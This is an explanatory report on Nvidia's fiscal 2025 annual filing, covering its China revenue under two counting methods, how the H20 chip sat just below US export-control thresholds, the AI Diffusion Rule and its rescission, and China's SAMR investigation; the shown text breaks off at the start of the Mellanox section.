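# Nvidia's fiscal 2025 annual report: China revenue, the AI Diffusion Rule and the SAMR investigation

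## What is the filing, and which export controls did Nvidia face when it was written?

Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2025) is the annual report that the American chip designer filed in February 2025 for its fiscal 2025, which ran from 29 January 2024 to 26 January 2025. Nvidia attributed $17.1 billion of revenue, 13.1% of its sales, to China, although the US government by then required a license for every shipment of its strongest chips there. Nvidia also warned investors about newer legal threats from the AI Diffusion Rule, a US regulation of January 2025 that would have required licenses for advanced AI chips worldwide, and from an investigation by China's competition authority, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR).

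### The 10-K as evidence

Most US public companies must file a 10-K each year with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. The SEC sets the topics and their order but does not vouch for the accuracy of what a company writes, according to *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, the agency's guide for investors. The company is responsible for that accuracy. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements, and the chief executive and chief financial officer must certify the document.

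Different parts of a 10-K deserve different degrees of trust. An independent accountant audits the financial statements and their notes, one of which breaks down Nvidia's revenue by region. Management's discussion and analysis is useful for understanding the company's motives, why its results changed and which trends might change them again, but it is management's own account. The risk factors list the most significant dangers to the company. The SEC's guide points out that, in practice, companies use this section to describe the risks themselves, not how they are dealing with them.

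Companies also write risk factors to protect themselves in court. Since 1995, US law has given companies a defense against some investor lawsuits over forecasts that go wrong, provided the forecasts came with meaningful warnings. Near the front of the filing, Nvidia states that its cautionary statements qualify its forward-looking ones. Leaving out a warning can hurt a company far more than including one that never comes true, so the risk factors run for pages, listing things that "could" or "may" happen, with no probabilities and few dollar figures. A risk factor is therefore good evidence that Nvidia thought a harm was possible, but poor evidence of how likely Nvidia thought it was.

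Some statements in the risk factors, however, describe the past, such as those about which licenses Nvidia had or had not received. No auditor checks them, but the ban on misleading statements covers them, and they deserve more weight than the warnings around them.

### Nvidia's size and the role of its chips

Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2025 was $130.5 billion, up 114% from the year before and up from $27.0 billion in fiscal 2023. The data center business brought in $115.2 billion, or 88% of the total. Computing products accounted for $102.2 billion of that and networking for $13.0 billion. Gaming, once the core of the company, contributed $11.4 billion. Nvidia attributed the growth to demand for Hopper, the chip generation that includes the H100, from customers who used it for large language models, recommendation engines and generative AI.

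These chips are graphics processing units (GPUs). *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that they suit AI well because training a model consists mainly of multiplying matrices and vectors, and a GPU does far more of those multiplications at once than a general-purpose processor. In 2017 Nvidia added dedicated circuits for this work, called Tensor Cores. In a single clock cycle, the first version could multiply two four-by-four matrices and add a third, which takes 64 multiply-and-add steps. The computing that large models demand doubles every six to ten months. Nvidia's data center GPUs are by far the most widely used chips for AI work, and Del Sozzo and colleagues found that AMD and Intel had narrowed the performance gap, but not by enough to shift the market much.

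One company's products are therefore an obvious first target for a government that wants to slow AI training in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS argued that AI models trained on advanced chips could help China design better weapons and speed up military planning and decisions.

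### The controls of 2022 and 2023

Nvidia's account of the controls starts in August 2022, when the US government announced license requirements for exporting the A100 and H100, and any system containing them, to China (including Hong Kong and Macau) and Russia. In October 2022, BIS issued a general rule that also covered future chips above certain levels of computing performance and chip-to-chip data transfer. Nvidia later moved some testing, validation and distribution work out of China and Hong Kong.

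Nvidia also kept selling in China, where it offered the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links between chips. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that Nvidia designed its China chips specifically to avoid control under the interconnect-speed test, which BIS dropped a year later.

In July 2023 the US government extended the license requirement for some A100 and H100 products beyond China and Russia. Nvidia now needed permission to ship them to particular buyers and to more parts of the world, among them a number of Middle Eastern countries.

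In October 2023, BIS made a large change to the controls by rewriting the thresholds. It had concluded that chips just outside the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled ones. The new license requirements applied to chips including the A100, A800, H100, H800, L4, L40, L40S and the RTX 4090, a gaming card. They covered China and several dozen other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China also needed a license wherever it took delivery.

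BIS set the rule to take effect on 17 November 2023, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the requirements applied immediately to the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S. The RTX 4090 was not included. The same requirements covered Blackwell, the generation Nvidia began shipping in volume at the end of fiscal 2025.

For China, the license requirement was in effect a ban. BIS had announced that it would review applications for China under a presumption of denial, while most of the other newly covered countries had a presumption of approval. In February 2025, Nvidia reported that it had received no license to ship the restricted products to China and that, as far as it knew, neither had its partners or customers. It did not report alongside this how many applications it had made, so it is unclear whether applications were refused or never filed, though the effect on sales was the same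 either way.

BIS had left open another route for less powerful data center chips and the strongest gaming cards, a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). An exporter with a written order from a Chinese customer notifies BIS before the first shipment. BIS and other agencies then have 25 calendar days to review the case before the exporter learns whether it may use the exception. According to Nvidia, this process had produced no approvals for customers in China either. Nvidia could therefore count on selling a data center chip there only if the chip was too weak to require notification.

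### Why the H20 needed no license

Nvidia wrote in its management's discussion that it had increased output of new products "designed specifically for China" that required no export license. The passage names no chip, but the description fits the H20, a cut-down Hopper processor that was due to enter mass production in the second quarter of 2024. The H20 needed no license because of two definitions in the October 2023 rule.

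The first is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate is the step D = A × B + C, which Tensor Cores perform. The industry counts each one as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the figure on the data sheet. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts, and the exporter must leave out the higher speeds that some chips reach on matrices with many zeros. In BIS's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

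Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimeters, of the chip's logic silicon made with modern non-planar transistors. BIS added it to stop buyers from assembling many small chips, each below the TPP limit, into something as powerful as the restricted ones.

Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* lists the H20 at 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 148 trillion at 16 bits. Multiplying either rate by its bit length gives 2,368 (296 × 8 or 148 × 16). TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives a density of 2.9. It labels the number "TFLOPs/die", which is not the unit in the rule, but the number is correct. The H20 uses the same 814-square-millimeter piece of silicon as the H100, and 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.91.

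BIS controls any data center chip that meets at least one of four tests in entry 3A090 of its control list.

| Test | TPP | Performance density | H20 (TPP 2,368, density 2.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | any | Not met: TPP too low |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Not met: density too low |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Not met: TPP 32 points short |
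| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Not met: density 0.3 short |

Data center chips under 3A090.a needed a full license, and those under 3A090.b could in principle go through the NAC process. The H20 meets none of the four tests, so neither requirement applied to it in fiscal 2025. Its TPP is only 1.3% below the 2,400 threshold, and had its TPP reached 2,400, its density would have brought it under 3A090.b.1. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, wrote before the launch that Nvidia had placed the H20 and two smaller China chips right at the limits for both performance and density.

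The H20 reached the TPP limit of 2,400 before the density limit of 3.2, because 814 square millimeters of silicon reaches that density only at a TPP of about 2,600. To exceed 2,400 without a license or notification, Nvidia would have had to keep density below 1.6, which takes more than 1,500 square millimeters of silicon, nearly twice the H20's area. Nvidia instead disabled part of an existing chip. It never published the core count, but a benchmark entry that Wccftech found lists 78 active processor blocks out of 144 on the full design. Disabling blocks lowers both TPP and density, because BIS divides TPP by the area of the whole die, including the disabled blocks.

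Nvidia gave up a great deal of raw computing power. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026), a study of how to run language models efficiently on given hardware, puts the H20's computing performance at about 15% of the H100's. That implies a TPP of nearly 16,000 for the H100, more than three times the 4,800 threshold. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, says the H100 exceeds the thresholds "by almost 10x", which is right when measured against 1,600, the lowest TPP figure in the rule.

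BIS set no limit, however, on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data. The H20 moves 4.0 terabytes per second, at least as much as the H100. It can perform 296 trillion operations per second, or 74 for each byte it fetches, compared with about 590 for the H100. When a task needs fewer than 74 operations per byte, memory bandwidth limits the H20's speed, and its lower computing power hardly matters. A language model writing its answer word by word typically needs fewer than that, so the H20 can do this about as fast as much more powerful chips. Reading a long prompt takes many more operations per byte, and the H20 is much slower than those chips at it.

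IFP's *The H20 Problem* describes the H20 as 20% faster than the banned H100 at inference, the running of a finished model, and SemiAnalysis had given a similar figure before production began. That is plausible for the stage when the model writes its answer word by word. It cannot hold for all of inference, because the H20's weak computing power makes it slower at reading the prompt. IFP was also arguing for a halt to H20 shipments because inference had become central to training and improving models, an argument that does not depend on the 20% figure. BIS had written its thresholds with training in mind, and the H20's computing power was weak enough to fall below them, while its fast memory kept it useful for much of what its buyers wanted to do.

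A chip designed this close to a legal limit is easy to ban, and Nvidia's risk factors warned that the US government might change the rules again, leaving the company with stock it could not sell and no way to develop a replacement. The US government did impose a license requirement on the H20 in April 2025. Nvidia also faced a risk from China, where a government agency had endorsed standards for new and renovated data centers that rate chips by computing performance per watt and per unit of memory bandwidth. Nvidia warned that China might apply these standards in a way that its products could not meet. The H20 was bound to score badly on the bandwidth measure because Nvidia had cut its computing performance to satisfy BIS but kept its memory fast.

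## How much did Nvidia sell to China, and what does the figure measure?

Nvidia's sales to China nearly tripled in two years by the method used in its fiscal 2025 10-K, while China's share of its revenue fell by more than a third. Under the method Nvidia adopted later in 2025, the share barely changed in fiscal 2025 and collapsed only the next year, when the US government restricted the H20. The case for attributing the falling share to export controls therefore depends heavily on which method is used.

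### Two ways of counting

Nvidia reported $17.1 billion in China revenue in its fiscal 2025 10-K, assigning each sale to the place where it invoiced the direct customer. Direct customers are mostly distributors and the manufacturers that build Nvidia's chips into boards and servers. Cloud providers and internet companies usually buy through these direct customers. Nvidia cautioned in the same note that the end customer and the shipping destination might be somewhere else.

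In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, Nvidia began reporting revenue by the location of each customer's headquarters. It recast the two earlier years on that basis in its fiscal 2026 10-K. The old and new figures both count Hong Kong as part of China.

| Fiscal year | China, billing basis ($ million) | Share of revenue | China, headquarters basis ($ million) | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
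| 2023 | 5,785 | 21.4% | – | – |
| 2024 | 10,306 | 16.9% | 12,330 | 20.2% |
| 2025 | 17,108 | 13.1% | 25,048 | 19.2% |
| 2026 | – | – | 19,677 | 9.1% |

In fiscal 2025, Nvidia's sales to China rose 66% measured by billing location and 103% measured by customer headquarters. The headquarters figure was $2.0 billion higher than the billing figure in fiscal 2024 and $7.9 billion higher in fiscal 2025. The difference equals sales to Chinese companies that Nvidia invoiced outside China, minus sales to foreign companies that it invoiced in China. Nvidia has not published these two amounts separately.

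### The Singapore line

Nvidia's billing table lists $23.7 billion for Singapore in fiscal 2025, which is 18% of the company's revenue and more than it invoiced in China. In a footnote, Nvidia explained that customers use Singapore to centralize their invoicing and that the products almost always go elsewhere. Shipments to Singapore were less than 2% of revenue, or under $2.6 billion, so at least $21 billion of the goods invoiced there went to other countries. Nvidia does not list those countries in the footnote.

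Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said on the August 2025 earnings call that customers based in the United States accounted for more than 99% of the data center computing revenue Nvidia had billed to Singapore in the latest quarter. Her figure covers a period after fiscal 2025, and a buyer's nationality does not show where its chips end up. Still, it suggests that the Singapore revenue came mainly from American companies, and that the $7.9 billion difference between the two China figures came largely from sales invoiced in other places or for other products.

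The headquarters table has no Singapore line, but it has a similar problem with Taiwan. Nvidia separately discloses how much of its Taiwanese revenue relates to end customers in the United States and Europe, so a sale to a Taiwanese server manufacturer apparently counts as Taiwanese even when the finished machines go to an American cloud company. The same would apply if they went to a Chinese one. Conversely, the table would count chips sold to a computer maker headquartered in China or Hong Kong as Chinese revenue, even if that company sold the machines containing them worldwide.

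Neither method tracks where the chips end up. If a reseller in a third country smuggled restricted processors into China, Nvidia would record the sale under the reseller's billing address or headquarters.

### How much revenue does the falling share represent?

One simple way to put a dollar value on the decline is to ask what Nvidia would have sold to China in fiscal 2025 if China had kept its fiscal 2024 share:

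- **Billing basis:** 16.9% of $130.5 billion is $22.1 billion, which is $5.0 billion more than the actual figure.
- **Headquarters basis:** 20.2% of $130.5 billion is $26.4 billion, which is $1.4 billion more than the actual figure.

The shortfall is thus more than three times as large on one basis as on the other, even though the company, year and customers are the same. These calculations assume that every extra sale in China would have displaced a sale elsewhere, leaving Nvidia's total revenue unchanged. If the extra sales had instead added to total revenue, the shortfalls would be $6.0 billion and $1.7 billion.

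Neither number is an estimate of what the export controls cost Nvidia. China's share of revenue can fall because sales to China grew slowly or because total revenue grew quickly, and Nvidia's total revenue more than doubled in fiscal 2025.

| Billing location | Fiscal 2024 ($ million) | Fiscal 2025 ($ million) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26,966 | 61,257 | 127% |
| Singapore | 6,831 | 23,684 | 247% |
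| Taiwan | 13,405 | 20,573 | 53% |
| China (including Hong Kong) | 10,306 | 17,108 | 66% |
| Other | 3,414 | 7,875 | 131% |
| Total | 60,922 | 130,497 | 114% |

Excluding the United States and Singapore, China's share of revenue was 38.0% in fiscal 2024 and 37.6% in fiscal 2025. Almost all of the decline in China's share by billing location therefore came from rapid growth in revenue billed to those two countries, which probably reflects American technology companies' spending on AI. That spending would have lowered China's share even without US restrictions on chip exports.

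The controls may still have reduced Nvidia's sales to China. Chinese companies also wanted to build large AI data centers, and without the controls their purchases might have grown as fast as American ones, but the revenue figures can't show how much they would have bought.

Fiscal 2024 is also a poor baseline. The 2022 controls applied throughout that year, and the October 2023 rule took effect in its final quarter. Holding China's share at the fiscal 2024 level therefore compares fiscal 2025 with a year that already had controls, though less strict ones for most of it.

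### The data center share

The China figure also covers gaming cards, workstation graphics and chips for cars, most of which Nvidia could sell there freely. Nvidia's data center revenue grew 142% worldwide in fiscal 2025, while its gaming revenue grew 9%. That difference alone would have reduced the share of Nvidia's revenue from any country that bought an above-average proportion of gaming cards.

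China's share of data center revenue would be a better guide to the effect of the export controls. Nvidia wrote in its fiscal 2025 10-K that its data center revenue in China had grown, but that China's share of all data center revenue remained "well below" the level before October 2023. It did not give the percentage or a dollar figure. A comparison with the period just before October 2023 also leaves out any earlier effect of the 2022 controls.

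Nvidia was more precise in its fiscal 2024 10-K, which put China's share of data center revenue at 19% in fiscal 2023 and 14% in fiscal 2024. The 14% share implies about $6.7 billion of data center sales to China and, if Nvidia calculated it on the billing basis, about $3.7 billion of other sales there. If each had grown at Nvidia's worldwide rate for that kind of product, China revenue would have been about $20.3 billion in fiscal 2025. The shortfall on the billing basis would then be $3.2 billion instead of $5.0 billion, so the mix of products would account for more than a third of the original gap.

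The best clue for fiscal 2025 comes from the February 2025 earnings call, where Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that China's percentage was about half of what it had been before the export controls. Half of 19% would be roughly $11 billion of data center sales. That is probably too low, because it would leave about $6 billion for everything else Nvidia billed to China, an increase of well over half in a year when gaming sales barely grew. Huang did not say which period he was comparing with, and a higher starting share would give a higher dollar figure.

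### The H20 license requirement

On 9 April 2025, ten weeks into fiscal 2026, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20, its main data center product for China. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, but the requirement stopped it from shipping another $2.5 billion. It also took a $4.5 billion charge.

The $2.5 billion is revenue that Nvidia expected in that quarter but did not get. The $4.5 billion is the cost of writing off H20 stock and commitments to buy components, because Nvidia no longer expected demand for them. Some of that stock was presumably meant for the orders Nvidia could not ship, so adding the two amounts would count part of the loss twice.

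Without the new requirement, H20 sales for the quarter would have been about $7.1 billion. In fiscal 2025, Nvidia's China revenue from all products averaged $6.3 billion a quarter on the higher headquarters basis. Demand for the H20 was evidently rising when the government stopped sales, although some buyers may have been stocking up because they expected a ban.

The effect on the annual figures was far clearer than the effect of the October 2023 rule. On the headquarters basis, revenue from China fell 21% in fiscal 2026, while Nvidia's total revenue grew by about 65%. This time revenue from China itself fell, so growth in the United States cannot explain the whole decline in China's share of the total.

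Nvidia still reported $19.7 billion in revenue from China that year. H20 sales made before 9 April account for less than a quarter of it, and later H20 sales added little. Roughly $15 billion must have come from other products, which is a good reason not to treat the headquarters figure as a count of AI chips entering China.

### Permission to sell again

The US government reversed course within months, and in August 2025 it began to license H20 sales to some Chinese customers. Officials said they expected the government to receive at least 15% of the revenue from those sales. Nvidia noted at the time that no published regulation required this.

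Nvidia's H20 chip brought in only about $50 million in the quarter to 26 October 2025, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *NVIDIA Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call*. That was less than 0.1% of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter, and about 1% of what the chip had earned in the ten weeks before the license requirement.

The US next moved to allow sales of a much stronger chip, the H200, which has the same computing power as the H100, nearly seven times the H20's TPP, and more memory. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump agreed to H200 sales to approved Chinese customers after a 2025 summit with Chinese leader Xi Jinping. In January 2026 the US government began reviewing applications individually, subject to security conditions, instead of presuming it would refuse them.

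The arrangement also came with a 25% tariff, which the US government collects when the chips enter the United States. The chip manufacturer TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and under the arrangement the chips go through the United States on their way to China. The government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

In February 2026, Nvidia assumed no data center computing revenue from China in its outlook for the following quarter. Kress, by then interim chief executive, said on 17 November 2026 that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October. Those sales were about 2% of both the total revenue ($115.8 billion) and the data center revenue ($107.6 billion) that Nvidia reported for that quarter. This share covers only one group of products, so it is not comparable with the 9.1% for all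 sales to China in fiscal 2026.

Kress also said that Nvidia was no longer shipping these products to China and had left them out of its guidance. She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent. The obstacle may have been Chinese policy rather than US licensing. Beijing had restricted H200 imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies needed more computing power. Reuters reported, in a story carried by AsiaOne, that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for shipment to the mainland and that several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

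The estimate of 600,000 stockpiled chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue. Dividing $2.4 billion by 600,000 gives $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of the price of an H200. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 96,000 chips. Unless the estimate is much too high, Nvidia must have booked most of the revenue from the stockpile in other quarters or not yet booked it.

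## What would the AI Diffusion Rule have done, and was Nvidia right about it?

The AI Diffusion Rule would have kept the existing restrictions on selling Nvidia's strongest chips to China and put new limits on sales to most other countries. Nvidia was right that the rule would bring licenses, quotas and paperwork, because all three are in its text. Nobody can check Nvidia's predictions about losing customers, because the US government dropped the rule two days before exporters had to comply.

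### Three tiers of countries

BIS published the rule as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) on 15 January 2025, five days before President Joe Biden left office. It required a license to send any chip in entry 3A090.a of the control list, or any computer containing one, to any country. That entry includes the H100, the H200 and the Blackwell data center chips, but not the H20. Gaming cards powerful enough to be covered, such as the RTX 4090, could still go to most countries under a license exception for chips not designed or marketed for data centers.

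For data center chips, the exceptions and the chances of getting a license depended on the country. Both Nvidia and *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, describe the groups of countries as tiers.

Tier 1 consisted of the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the European Union. Companies there could keep buying chips without a license, but each buyer had to certify that it would not pass them to companies from outside Tier 1 without permission. Tier 3 consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. BIS left its strict controls on them unchanged.

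Tier 2 was everywhere else, including India, Israel, Singapore, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Switzerland and Poland. Nvidia counted "over 150 countries" in it, which is about right, since subtracting Tier 1 and roughly two dozen embargoed countries from the world's 195 or so leaves a little over 150.

The rules depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where it operated. The German subsidiary of an Indian company, for example, could not use the Tier 1 exception. According to Perkins Coie, BIS would have presumed approval for license applications from companies headquartered in Tier 1. An American company building a data center in India would therefore have had better terms than an Indian competitor there, whose purchases would have been subject to India's quota.

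### The quotas in H100s

BIS set its limits in TPP, added up over all the chips a buyer or country received. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limits convert to H100s as follows.

| Limit for Tier 2 | TPP (million) | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 | 1,700 |
| Licensed purchases, per country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 | 50,000 |
| The same, with the maximum increase for government assurances | 1,580 | 100,000 |
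| National validated end user, per company and country, early 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| The same, in 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

Small orders needed no license, only certificates and notices to BIS. But this exception was of limited use to Nvidia's usual sales channels because the exporter had to ship directly to the final owner, not through a distributor. A server manufacturer that exported its machines straight to a university or bank could have used it.

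For larger orders, the seller would have had to apply for a license and show a firm purchase order. BIS would have presumed approval until the country reached its quota of 790 million TPP and refused applications after that. It could have doubled the quota for a country whose government promised to protect the chips. The quota covered all three years combined. Newer chips would have used it up faster. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, performs about 4,500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, for a TPP of 36,000, so the quota would have covered only about 22,000 of them.

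Data center operators could avoid the country quota by becoming validated end users, the rule's term for companies that BIS had approved after a security review. The approval came in two forms:

- A universal validated end user had its headquarters in Tier 1 and could build data centers anywhere outside Tier 3 with one authorization. It could keep no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside Tier 1, and no more than 7% in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.
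- A national validated end user could come from any country outside Tier 3, but needed approval for each country and had a quota that rose every quarter until 2027.

These purchases did not count toward the country quota, and several national validated end users could operate in the same country, so a country's total could exceed 50,000 chips. By 2027, one approved company could have had more than six times that number. BIS set the company quotas about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

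### Model weights and the 120-day delay

BIS also restricted the export of model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training. The control covered unpublished weights from models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including models trained abroad on chips subject to US export rules. BIS would by default have denied licenses to export these weights outside Tier 1, but companies headquartered in Tier 1 could have stored their models in Tier 2 countries under certain security conditions.

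The rule exempted models with published weights. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best published model, because a hostile government could download the published one instead. BIS put no new restrictions on using a model over the internet. Nvidia sells chips, so these provisions affected its customers more than the company.

The 10²⁶ threshold also helps show how strict the chip quotas were. An H100's TPP corresponds to about 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. Running together at 40% of that speed, 50,000 H100s would perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months. The 1,700 chips allowed under the small-order limit would take nearly five years. A Tier 2 country could have trained a model at the threshold within its ordinary quota, but only by putting nearly all of its chips into one project.

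Exporters had until 15 May 2025, 120 days after publication, to comply with most of the rule. BIS said it wanted to give companies time to study and comment on the rule. The delay also left President Donald Trump's administration to decide whether to enforce it. Shipments from 13 January onward counted toward the quotas, so a country could not stock up during the delay without using part of its allowance.

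### Why BIS wanted a worldwide rule

BIS gave two main reasons for extending the controls beyond China. First, according to public reporting that BIS considered credible, Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips in countries where sellers needed no license. Second, a worldwide license requirement would let officials see who was buying chips and where the chips went. BIS established that chips had reached China through foreign subsidiaries but did not estimate how many.

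The other reason was that BIS wanted the largest data centers, which train the most advanced models, to stay in the United States and countries where it considered theft and diversion less likely. This explains why a Tier 2 buyer with no connection to China would still have faced a quota. This reason is easier to dispute, because the quotas would have limited legitimate buyers as well as smugglers.

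*The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the policy could backfire. Tier 2 countries that could not buy enough American chips would have an incentive to turn to open-source AI, which China was promoting through companies such as DeepSeek. This might produce a rival set of AI technologies led by China.

Defenders of the rule replied that it would affect only a handful of countries, since most of the world's AI data centers were in the United States and other Tier 1 countries. CSIS thinks this seriously understates the effect and points to Malaysia, which was on course to become the third-largest data center country by 2026. The two claims are compatible, because a quota can have little effect on Nvidia's total sales but a large effect on Malaysia. The risk of countries turning to China depends mostly on the few with large data center plans.

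A Tier 2 country also does not need to reject American chips to adopt Chinese models, because published weights run on Nvidia hardware. CSIS's argument is therefore more persuasive as a warning about American influence than as a forecast of Nvidia's sales.

### Nvidia's list of harms

Nvidia warned in its 10-K that the rule could shrink its market in Tier 2. The rule included a license requirement and quotas, but whether they would have reduced sales depends on how much each country wanted to buy. At an assumed price of $25,000 per chip, a country's three-year quota of 50,000 H100s would have cost $1.25 billion, and most of the 150 countries would probably not have spent that much. The quota could have limited sales to countries planning very large data centers, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, unless their companies became validated end users. Slow reviews might also have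 delayed sales that BIS was willing to approve.

The filing does not show how much revenue was at stake, because Nvidia reported its sales by billing location, not destination. If Nvidia could sell every chip its suppliers made, it might have sold Tier 1 buyers the chips it was not allowed to sell elsewhere, and lost little revenue in the short run.

Nvidia also feared that the rule would favor large cloud companies, which might then choose chips of their own design. The rule did favor some of them, because universal status was open only to companies from Tier 1, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all design AI chips. But BIS counted every chip above the 3A090.a threshold toward the geographic limits, whoever designed it, so a cloud company would have gained no extra room under those limits by replacing Nvidia's chips with equally powerful ones of its own. Nvidia's worry makes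 sense only as a prediction about market power, since the customers gaining ground abroad would have been those with an alternative to Nvidia.

The warning that customers would turn to foreign suppliers is also a prediction. BIS applied the same license requirement to foreign-made chips produced with US technology, a category that includes nearly all advanced chips made outside China, so buyers trying to avoid the quotas would have had to look mainly to Chinese manufacturers such as Huawei. Some might have done so, or at least started planning for it, but the rule's text cannot show whether those manufacturers had enough chips to sell.

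Compliance costs, by contrast, were certain. Sellers would have had to collect certificates, track each buyer's total and apply for licenses that generally lasted one year. BIS expected about 800 additional filings, each taking 30 to 90 minutes. Those estimates cover the forms but not the work of investigating customers or securing data centers, so the true cost would have been higher.

Nvidia's concern about product development was partly justified. BIS created an exception for private companies that develop, manufacture or store the chips outside Tier 3, and shipments under it did not count toward country quotas. But companies could not use the exception to train AI models. Nvidia has engineering teams in Israel and India, both in Tier 2, and any group there that trained models would have needed another way to get the chips.

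Retaliation by foreign governments was the most speculative item on the list. The rule did not make retaliation inevitable, although the United States was imposing quotas on friendly countries, including some NATO allies. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an account of the later rules, says that partners and allies did protest, but protests fall well short of measures against Nvidia.

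### The rescission

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. It told its officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime and promised a replacement. Rescinding the rule would remove quotas that might have pushed buyers toward Huawei. BIS also gave buyers a legal reason to avoid Huawei by warning that using advanced Chinese AI chips, including certain Huawei Ascend models, could violate US export controls.

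In its next quarterly report, filed at the end of May 2025, Nvidia told investors that the government planned to replace the rule. The company did not know what the replacement would require or when it would come.

BIS had said it would formalize the rescission in the Federal Register, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), but took 18 months to do so. It formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 as part of *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in which it confirmed that it had never enforced the rule. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept two parts of the rule, the exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of US rules over foreign-made chips.

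Nvidia never had to sell under the quotas, so the harms it listed had no chance to occur. Its rapid growth since then therefore does not prove its warnings wrong.

### Chinese companies' use of chips abroad

Chinese companies operating outside China had needed a license to buy advanced chips since November 2023, but the promise not to enforce the 2025 rule left some doubt about this older requirement. Quartz (2026) reports that the question was whether Chinese AI companies had been able to buy high-end processors through operations in countries such as Malaysia.

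On 31 May 2026, BIS said in guidance that the older requirement had applied all along. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that the promise of non-enforcement had never covered buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. BIS let "bona fide" data center operators keep using and servicing their existing chips until further notice, but did not define the term.

A Chinese company could still use advanced chips without buying them, by renting time in a data center. The AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted this to some extent by requiring Tier 1 buyers to certify that they would not rent outsiders enough computing power to train a model above the 10²⁶ threshold. The November 2026 rule addresses such rentals directly. According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency's press release, the Treasury Department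 and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

Exporters now need a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to supply a "significant" amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, in one data center or several linked ones. Running at 40% of their peak speed, that many chips would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the new limit covers far smaller users than the old certification did. The license requirement also applies if an operator starts serving such customers after the chips have arrived.

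BIS reviews these applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show users, because it considered them less of a security threat. The exemption could be hard to police if an operator can switch the same chips between recommending videos and training language models.

BIS also imposed a license requirement on shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion. All five would have been in Tier 2. American companies building there are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements, so where a buyer is headquartered again affects how freely it can buy. Both administrations agreed that diversion through third countries was a problem, but the second added a license requirement for five more countries instead of requiring licenses worldwide.

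Data centers that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legality of these earlier arrangements could be challenged.

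## What was China's regulator investigating, and what came of it?

SAMR was investigating whether Nvidia had broken promises it made in 2020 to win approval for its purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli networking company. According to Nvidia, the dispute was about its compliance with US export controls, which forced it to sell weaker chips in China than elsewhere. SAMR issued a preliminary finding against Nvidia in September 2025, but by early December 2026 it had announced no final decision or fine.

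### The Mellanox conditions

Mellanox made equipment that connects servers at high speed. Training a large AI model means dividing the work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a slow network leaves chips idle. Nvidia paid $6.9 billion for the company.

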